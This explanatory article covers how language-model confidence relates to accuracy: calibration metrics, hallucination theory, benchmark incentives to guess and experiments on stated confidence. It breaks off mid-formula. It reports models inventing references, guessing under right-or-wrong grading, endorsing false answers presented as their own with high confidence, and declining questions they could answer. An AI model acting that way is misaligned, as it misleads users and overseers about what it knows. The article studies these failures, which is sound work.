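# How a language model's confidence relates to its accuracy on facts and references

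## How a model answers, and how confidence and accuracy are measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, find literature and judge sources. Their answers sound about equally assured whether they are right or wrong. When a model does give some signal of its confidence, how far can a reader rely on it?

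Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Meteorologists needed the concept to grade forecasts such as "70% chance of rain", and in 1950 one of them, Glenn Brier, published a score that researchers now use to grade language models.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token (either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A model answering from memory, meaning without a search engine or database, uses only this process. After "The capital of Australia is", most of the probability may go to "Canberra" and a little to "Sydney". These probabilities come from training, which adjusted billions of internal numbers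 until continuations of that sort became likely, rather than from a list of capitals.

A model generates a reference the same way. Suppose a user asks where Brier published the score. The correct reference is "Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability", *Monthly Weather Review*, volume 78, issue 1, pages 1–3. The model writes this from left to right, choosing each token based on the ones before it. A famous article appears in many reference lists, so the correct continuation tends also to be the most likely one. For an obscure article, the training text may contain the reference only once or not at all. The model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the most likely continuation is then something like a surname common in the field, a plausible year, or a title in the field's usual style. The result may be an invented reference, which cites a work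 that does not exist, or a reference with a metadata error, which gives the wrong author, year, journal or identifier for a work that does exist.

Small chances of error compound over the length of a reference. If a reference has ten parts and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole reference has only about a 60% chance of being right.

Unlike a language model, a library catalogue stores each record as a unit, so the year stays attached to the title. If a user searches for a work the catalogue doesn't hold, the search returns nothing, and the user learns that the work isn't there. A language model has no equivalent of this empty result. It generates "I can't find such an article" token by token, like any other text, and only where training has made that reply likely.

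When a model can search, the surrounding software sends out a query and adds the retrieved pages to the text the model works from. The records are real, but the model still generates its answer token by token, so it can miscopy a year or cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. Because search changes the text the model works from, an error rate measured from memory does not carry over to the same model with search, or the other way round.

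Users interact with an assistant built from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. A base model may continue a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common in writing. To turn it into an assistant, developers post-train it on example dialogues, people's ratings of competing answers, and tasks with checkable results. The post-trained model answers in a helpful tone, follows instructions about format, declines some requests and can call tools. Post-training does not add a catalogue of facts or references, and grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" can push a model towards guessing.

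Post-training also changes how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the post-trained versions, confidence signals taken from the model's own probabilities were generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their values were further from the actual rate of correct answers.

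### What can count as confidence

Token probability is the most direct signal: the probability the model's own computation assigns to each piece of text it produces. On a multiple-choice question a researcher reads off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescales them to sum to one. For a free-text answer of $n$ tokens, a common choice is the average log-probability, which *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses as its baseline:

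$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability that belongs to one fact. Terranova and colleagues found that token probability was the best calibrated of their signals on multiple-choice questions but not in free text, where they interpreted it as a measure of fluency. Written reasoning also distorts token probability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", that sentence biases the probability of C in the final answer. Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities.

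Stated confidence avoids that obstacle. The researcher asks the model to write its confidence as a number, such as "85%". This works with any chat model, but the numbers are coarse. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports.

Researchers can also measure confidence by how often a model repeats an answer, which doesn't require seeing its probabilities or asking it for a number. They ask the same question ten times with some randomness, and if seven of the ten answers are "1950", confidence in "1950" is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.0.

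A model can also express confidence through hedging words, such as "I think", "probably" or "almost certainly". Someone has to translate these into numbers before scoring them, and readers interpret them differently. When Terranova and colleagues asked ten English-speaking annotators to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer conveyed, the average range was 23 percentage points wide.

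Finally, a model can decline by saying "I don't know" or refusing to supply an answer or reference. This is a yes-or-no signal, but a researcher can change how often the model declines by changing the penalty for a wrong answer.

These measures of confidence overlap only in part. In four models, including GPT-4o, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and a recalibrated confidence signal, and each helped predict when a model would decline to answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a sharper conflict in five small Qwen2.5 models. They asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and separately let them choose between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer,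 minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Under those rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Researchers can also train a small classifier on a network's internal activations to predict correctness, which gives another measure.

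A confidence number can also refer to either of two things. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes confidence in one particular answer from the model's chance of answering the question correctly. A model that gets a date right in six runs out of ten has a 60% chance on that question. The user sees only one of those ten answers, and the appropriate confidence in it may be well above or below 60%.

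### The measures

For a set of $N$ answers, $c_i$ is the confidence attached to answer $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the average of the $z_i$.

Calibration is the requirement that, among answers given at confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right. *CALIBER* (2026) writes it as

$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

so that of the answers given at 80%, 80% are right. Overconfidence is a blunter quantity, average confidence minus average accuracy when the difference is positive:

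$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i$$

A negative difference means the model is underconfident. A model with a difference of zero can still be badly calibrated if it is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) catches that case. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin $b$, holding $n_b$ answers, one takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

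$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. The formula uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so an ECE of 0.10 may come from an overconfident model or an underconfident one. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence alongside ECE.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

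$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a model minimises its expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. Suppose an answer has a true chance $t$ of being right and the model gives $p$. The expected penalty is $t(1-p)^2 + (1-t)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-t)^2 + t(1-t)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, so the best report is $p = t$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A model that guesses at random among four options and gives 25% each time scores 0.1875, which is a natural baseline. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses that baseline and scores a refusal as a random guess at 25%, since leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most on hard questions look better than they are.

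Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the level of the numbers. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name inherited from radar. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

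$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the confidence values perfectly separate correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of them doesn't change it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC as its preferred measure for this reason, since stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement between sampled answers changes in steps.

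### Two models, one hundred questions

An invented example shows how far these measures can part company. Two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right.

Model A gives every answer 70% confidence. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its ECE is 0. The squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for each right answer and 0.7² = 0.49 for each wrong one. With 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, its Brier score is (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. Its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

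Model B gives 70 answers a confidence of 95%, and 63 of them are right. It gives the other 30 a confidence of 40%, and 7 of them are right. Accuracy is 90% in the high group, 5 points below the stated confidence, and about 23% in the low group, almost 17 points below. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.085. The squared penalties add up to 12.675 over the 100 answers, so the Brier score is about 0.127. The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 63 × 23 = 1,449 pairs, and 602 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,750 / 2,100, or 0.83.

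| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 78.5% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.085 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.127 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. A researcher with time to verify 30 answers has to pick them at random, and will find about 9 of the 30 errors. With Model B, the same researcher can check the 30 answers marked 40% and find 23 errors. Model B's fault is also easier to fix, because anyone who has its track record can read "95%" as 90% and "40%" as 23%. This brings the ECE to zero and keeps the answers in the same order. Relabelling can't fix Model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

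The Brier score favours B because it rewards both qualities. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits it into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy, so it is larger when accuracy varies more between groups. Uncertainty is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is overall accuracy, and equals 0.21 for both models. Model A's reliability and resolution terms are both zero. For Model B, miscalibration adds about 0.010 to the Brier score and resolution subtracts about 0.093.

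Real models show the same pattern. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions, which their small Qwen2.5 models answered correctly 28% of the time. Calibrated stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement across ten samples, 0.033 against 0.068. But its Brier score was worse, 0.171 against 0.147, because agreement had twice the resolution. The stated numbers clustered near the models' average success rate, much as Model A's do, which keeps ECE low whatever other faults the signal has.

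### Why ECE depends on the grouping

Unlike the Brier score and AUROC, ECE has the weakness that its value depends on how the bins are chosen. For example, a model might give 95% confidence on 50 answers and get 40 right, and give 45% on another 50 and get 30 right. If the two groups are in separate bins, confidence is 15 points too high in the first and 15 points too low in the second, so the ECE is 0.15. If all 100 answers are in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

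Very narrow bins can hold too few answers to measure accuracy reliably. With two answers in a bin, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows gaps by chance. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Sample size therefore matters too. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that ECE falls as the number of test questions grows, even when the model's calibration stays the same.

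The choice of bins can change the ECE. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Dai and Wang used the same answers and confidences and got an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. They attribute the difference to the bunching of stated confidence, since moving a bin's edge reassigns many answers at once when most sit at 90, 95 or 100. The effect is sometimes smaller. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, recomputed ECE for a Llama 3 model in languages other than English with 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins, and it stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. Changing the bins will usually leave a large ECE large, but it may erase a difference of two or three hundredths between two models.

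### Why ECE misleads between models of different accuracy

A more serious difficulty arises when the models differ in how often they are right. Suppose two models attach 95% to everything they write. One is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35, and the first looks far better calibrated, though neither has given any sign of telling its good answers from its bad ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, put the point in general form. If every answer gets the same confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$ is no higher than $q$, then

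$$\text{ECE} = q - a, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

A rise in accuracy alone lowers ECE, and it also lowers the Brier score whenever $q$ is above one half.

They then tested whether this matters in practice. Across eight pairs of open models or settings and five question sets, a bigger lead in accuracy tended to go with a bigger apparent lead in ECE (a correlation of −0.67). Their remedy, "accuracy-controlled evaluation" (ACE), repeats each comparison in three ways. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweights the more accurate model's answers until its share of correct answers equals the other model's. The third has both models rate the same pool of candidate answers. The model with the lower raw ECE kept its lead under all three checks in only 28% of 120 comparisons. Reversals were much less common when the two models'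 accuracy differed by less than ten points.

The models were open ones from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with up to 120 billion parameters. The exact rates may not hold for the leading commercial systems, but the algebra does not depend on the model.

The accuracy-controlled ECE cannot simply replace the raw one, because it can penalize a model for failing to anticipate errors it did not make. A model that states 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its answers to mimic 60% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.30. For a user deciding how far to trust "95%" on a certain kind of question, raw ECE on that kind of question is the relevant figure. However, a lower ECE does not by itself prove that one model is better than another at assessing its own answers. That claim needs the accuracy control, or at least an AUROC beside the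 ECE.

### Five questions about a citation

All these measures treat an answer as either right or wrong. That is easy to decide when the question is the capital of Australia, but a citation can be right in one respect and wrong in another. There are at least five separate questions to ask about it.

- Does the work exist? Brier's article does, and a catalogue can confirm it.
- Are its details right? A reference that puts the article in 1952, or in another journal, contains a metadata error, though a patient reader may still find the work.
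- Does it support the claim? Brier's article is a sound source for the Brier score. Cited for the weaknesses of ECE, it would be a real work with perfect details and no bearing on the point, since ECE came decades later.
- Is it credible? A paper can exist, and say just what the citation implies, and rest on a poor experiment.
- What is absent from the list? A bibliography on scoring forecasts that includes Brier and omits Murphy has no false entry in it, and it leaves out the decomposition.

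The questions differ in how their answers can be checked. Existence and details can be checked against a record, so a researcher can score thousands of references and compute an ECE or an AUROC from them. To check support, someone has to read the work. Credibility depends on the judgement of experts, who disagree. Absence is a property of the whole list, so scoring it requires an independent idea of what the list should contain. When a model attaches "90% confident" to a reference, the number could refer to existence, details, support or credibility, and unless the prompt specifies which, a researcher cannot tell whether it was right.

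## The theory of why trained models guess

A language model asked for the birthday of someone it has no record of will often give a date rather than decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, a term that also covers invented references.

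Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has worked out two explanations with different co-authors. The first is that a base model that imitates text well will produce falsehoods about facts its training text rarely mentions, even if that text contains no errors. The second is that most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who select for high scores after this initial training also select for guessing.

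### Estimating what the training text lacks

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from the old statistical problem of estimating, from a sample, how likely the next observation is to be something new. Alan Turing found a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the number of things that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

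Suppose ten documents each state one person's birthday. Four give Einstein's, three give Darwin's, and three give the birthdays of three other people. Three of the ten documents state a birthday that appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is that 30% of further documents will state a birthday not yet in the collection. This is a natural estimate because any of the ten documents could stand in for the next one, and three of them state a birthday missing from the other nine. With $n$ documents, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

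### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody can work out from other facts by following a rule. Their running example is who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. Arithmetic is not arbitrary, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong.

Suppose a base model is trained on a million documents that each report one lunch, and half of the documents report a lunch mentioned nowhere else. By the Good-Turing estimate, about half of all further documents of this kind would report lunches absent from the training text. A base model learns to produce text in the proportions in which it occurs, so about half of its output should also report lunches absent from training. But nothing in the training text indicates which of the unseen lunches took place, and for each one that did, vast numbers did not. Nearly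 all of that half will therefore be false, even though every training document was true.

The formal result holds with at least 99% probability, for any method of training:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the Good-Turing estimate, which is 0.5 in the example. If there are a million possible false lunches for each true one, the third term is 0.0003, and with a million documents the last term is 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would then produce falsehoods at least 49% of the time.

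Miscalibration in this formula measures how the model's output differs from real text. The formula sorts all possible statements into groups with similar probability under the model. The model is calibrated if it gives each group a total probability equal to that group's share of real text, spread evenly over the statements in the group. A program that only repeats its training documents never states a falsehood, but it gives no probability to unseen lunches, which make up half of real reports. Its miscalibration is about 0.5, which cancels the first term, so the formula gives no minimum error rate.

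The proof assumes an unchanging world, independent documents with at most one fact each, no false training documents and no prompt. Real training text breaks all of these conditions, and errors in it would only add to the model's falsehoods. The result depends most on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also prove a looser version, in which the likeliest unseen statement may be up to $r$ times as likely as the average one, and the third term grows by the same factor. If many people eat the same lunch every day, $r$ becomes so large that the bound is useless, and a model may indeed guess those lunches correctly.

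Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to this assumption for scientific statements. If it held everywhere, a model could almost never state a new truth. But known chemistry makes some untried formulas much more plausible than others. They add a set of candidate statements that each have a chance between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. The expected ratio of truths to falsehoods among the candidates a model generates then lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every candidate has an even chance, the model produces on average one falsehood for each discovery. Structure in the facts therefore lowers the error rate but doesn't eliminate it. Strangers' birthdays have hardly any such structure, so the original argument holds for them.

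### Calibrated text and calibrated confidence

"Calibrated" in the title of the 2024 paper describes the probabilities a model assigns to text, not the confidence it states. Suppose a base model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. It is well calibrated as a model of text, but any date it generates will be wrong 364 times in 365. An assistant built on this model might add "I'm 95% sure", which would be badly overconfident, or "this is a guess, with a chance of about 0.3%", which would be right. The theorem applies to the generated dates, not to these statements of confidence.

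A model could therefore generate many falsehoods and label each one accurately. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a model that is right 90% of the time when it says "90%" must make more errors than another model.

### Testing the prediction

If the argument is right, errors from memory should rise with the share of facts seen only once in training. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen facts went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The increase was less than one for one because miscalibration, which the formula subtracts,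 also rose.

The formula also implies that a model's hallucination rate can fall below the share of facts seen once only if the model becomes miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by deliberately miscalibrating small language models trained on invented biographies. In T5-Small, with about 28% of facts seen once, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Miscalibration rose and hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, repetition in the last stage made hallucinations more common, while repetition at the start cut them by 8 to 10%. The theory does not explain why the timing matters. Because the effects varied so much in size between models, Miao and Kearns use the bound to predict the direction of change rather than exact rates. These models are tiny and old by current standards, but the researchers could set how often each fact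 appeared in training, which nobody can do with a commercial system that has already been trained.

### Why references should be easier

Kalai and Vempala say their argument gives no reason for models to invent references. Articles are listed in CVs, institutional pages, indexes and other articles' reference lists, and even one that nobody cites usually appears in several of these places. The bound applies separately to each kind of fact, so a model could have a high minimum error rate for lunches and one near zero for article titles.

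The mathematics of this remark is sound, but a minimum near zero still allows errors. It means only that missing information doesn't force them. The premise that references recur is also inferred from how publishing works, since neither Kalai paper counts references in a training corpus. It is most convincing for well-known articles. The once-seen problem returns for very recent papers, and for obscure ones whose traces online never reached the training text. Page numbers and identifiers probably recur less often than titles. A user may also ask for an article supporting a point that no article supports, which the proof doesn't cover.

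Yet models have invented references in large numbers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2025 paper, proposes that a neural network stores references poorly because its internal numbers also have to encode everything else the model has learned. A plain database built from the same training text would be more reliable. This explanation can be tested. If it is right, models with more capacity should invent fewer references, and looking references up in such a database should help even though it contains nothing the model hasn't already seen.

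### Generating statements and recognising true ones

Kalai and colleagues reach the earlier result by a more general route, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Picture an exam in which half of the items are true statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in text, and half are falsehoods picked at random. The task is to mark each item valid or invalid. Any base model can sit this exam: mark an item valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible falsehoods. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, then

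$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{exam error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the model and real text in how much probability falls above the threshold.

The proof covers the mistakes on each side of the threshold. A falsehood that the model marks as valid makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the exam, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. If the model rejects true statements that together make up a share $x$ of real text, they make up $x/2$ of the exam. A calibrated model also puts about $x$ of its own probability below the threshold. True statements can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each gets no more than $1/|E|$. The rest goes to falsehoods. So on both sides, errors in writing are about double the errors in recognition.

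A model that wrongly marks 10% of the items in the exam will produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. For birthdays it has never seen, a model can do no better than a coin toss in the exam, and almost everything it generates about them is false.

Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its score on the training objective, so training removes the mismatch.

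Known causes of classification errors can also cause errors in generated text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. A model may also be badly suited to a task. For example, language models have miscounted letters because they receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. False training text and questions unlike those in training can also lead to errors.

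This version allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid reply, and it gives a much more useful bound for birthdays. Each birthday has only 364 false dates for its one true date, so the third term of the 2024 formula subtracts 300/364, or 0.82, which makes that bound nearly useless. The newer formula subtracts only 2/364. If 20% of birthday facts appear just once among a hundred million training examples, a calibrated base model should give false dates at least 18% of the time.

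### Whether a model that declines escapes

A program that looks up questions in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". The bound does not constrain this program because it no longer imitates text, which makes $\delta$ large. Kalai and Vempala had already argued that post-training reduces hallucinations but worsens calibration. They reprint OpenAI's 2023 chart of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained one less so. They caution that the chart measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

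Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text is not enough to make a model decline when it would otherwise guess. If a third of the replies to birthday questions in that text were "I don't know", a calibrated base model would decline about a third of the time and give a date the rest of the time. The writers of those replies declined because they themselves didn't know the birthday, which has little to do with which birthdays appear in the model's training text. That takes further training that rewards the model for declining in those cases.

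### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, common tests reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get nothing. An answer with a chance $c$ of being right scores $c$ points on average, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance does better on average than declining. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The exception, WildBench, gave some credit for declining, though its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

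This grading can rank the less reliable model first. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors. Search does not change the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than a refusal when the search finds nothing useful.

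Examiners have long dealt with guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points and declining costs nothing. Answering with a chance $c$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$c - (1-c)L$$

This is above zero exactly when $c > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold $t$, set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

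For $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, and for $t = 0.75$ it is 3. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for the latter, a slip that the journal version corrects. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) The average scores show how the best choice changes:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | $t = 0.5$, penalty 1 | $t = 0.75$, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
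| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Declining scores 0 in every column. A model that is 60% confident should answer when the penalty is 1 and decline when it is 3. Giving credit of $t$ for declining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in the question, so that a model can adjust to them as a student does. In the journal version, they call this an open rubric.

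### What happened when models knew the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. They also added a simple safeguard: the model writes two separate answers, judges whether they agree, and declines if they don't. The accuracy and penalty scores they report imply these rates, to within a point or so, when the question did not mention scoring:

| Model | Right / wrong, single answer | Right / wrong, with safeguard |
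|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every model's score.

Telling models the scoring rule changed their behaviour without adding to their knowledge, as expected if incentives matter. The researchers told the models that declining would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, when scored with that penalty and without the safeguard. When told instead that only correct answers earn credit, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its accuracy from 37% to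 46%, so it had been declining some questions it could answer.

The theory also predicts that a model answering only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$ will be right on more than a share $t$ of the questions it answers. All four models declined more often as the stated reward for declining rose, but they fell short of that accuracy at the higher rewards. At the rewards equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, their average penalty scores without the safeguard were negative, which means that fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were right. They would have scored better by declining every question. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers, measures the same weakness in a wider range of models.

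### Where the incentive argument is weaker

The derivation treats $c$ as known. A model can follow the rule only if some signal inside it tracks its chance of being right and also controls its decision to answer. The small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often declined to answer questions where they had stated 90% confidence or more, so we cannot assume that models have such a signal.

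Some errors are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points to common misconceptions that models pick up from human writing. A model that is 95% confident in a popular myth will repeat it under a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 for wrong answers. The penalty helps only if training corrects the model's confidence.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, because people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A model might learn to decline when an exam states a penalty and keep guessing elsewhere.

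The claim that benchmarks shape models' behaviour is less well supported than the arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. That is plausible, but their experiment only changed the instructions given to finished models. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one under right-or-wrong grading and one under penalties. Their analysis also does not separate errors due to missing knowledge from errors due to the reward for answering. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out to separate them with a preregistered experiment on references.

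## Experiments that ask models how sure they are

The theory of guessing explains why models produce false answers, but it does not predict the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. Researchers who compare this stated confidence with accuracy mostly find overconfidence, though its size varies widely with the difficulty and format of the questions.

### Eleven models on six question sets

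Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from the 2024 and 2025 generations, having committed to an analysis plan in advance. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%.

Two of the six question sets test knowledge. BoolQ has true-or-false trivia, and SciQ has multiple-choice science questions. SAT-EN tests reading comprehension, and LSAT-AR contains logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. In HaluEval, the model receives a passage, a question and an answer presented as its own earlier one, and gives the probability that this answer is right. About half of these answers are deliberately false. The sixth set, LifeEval, is about life expectancy. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option, and the researchers used the probability for the favoured option.

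Two OpenAI models show how much the result depends on the question set. GPT-4o answers directly, while o3 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Question set | GPT-4o: accuracy / confidence | o3: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85% / 93% | 86% / 83% |
| SciQ | 97% / 92% | 98% / 83% |
| SAT-EN | 93% / 79% | 98% / 76% |
| LSAT-AR | 36% / 86% | 97% / 82% |
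| HaluEval | 52% / 76% | 52% / 54% |
| LifeEval | 55% / 60% | 54% / 54% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and o3 was underconfident by 15, because the puzzles were hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3. The two models' stated confidence differed by only four points.

On BoolQ, one of the two knowledge sets, every model except o3 was overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average confidence of 99% but got 85% right. On the other, SciQ, where accuracy ran from 91% to 98%, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. The models differed most on HaluEval. There, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4 answers that were right 52% of the time and presented them as its own work. It endorsed nearly all of them, with an average confidence of 96%.

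### LifeEval: difficulty taken from life tables

Logic puzzles and trivia differ in more than difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical question describes an American by sex and an age already reached, such as a man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states how sure it is that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

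The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess $g$ and a margin $r$, it is

$$p = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i \, q_i$$

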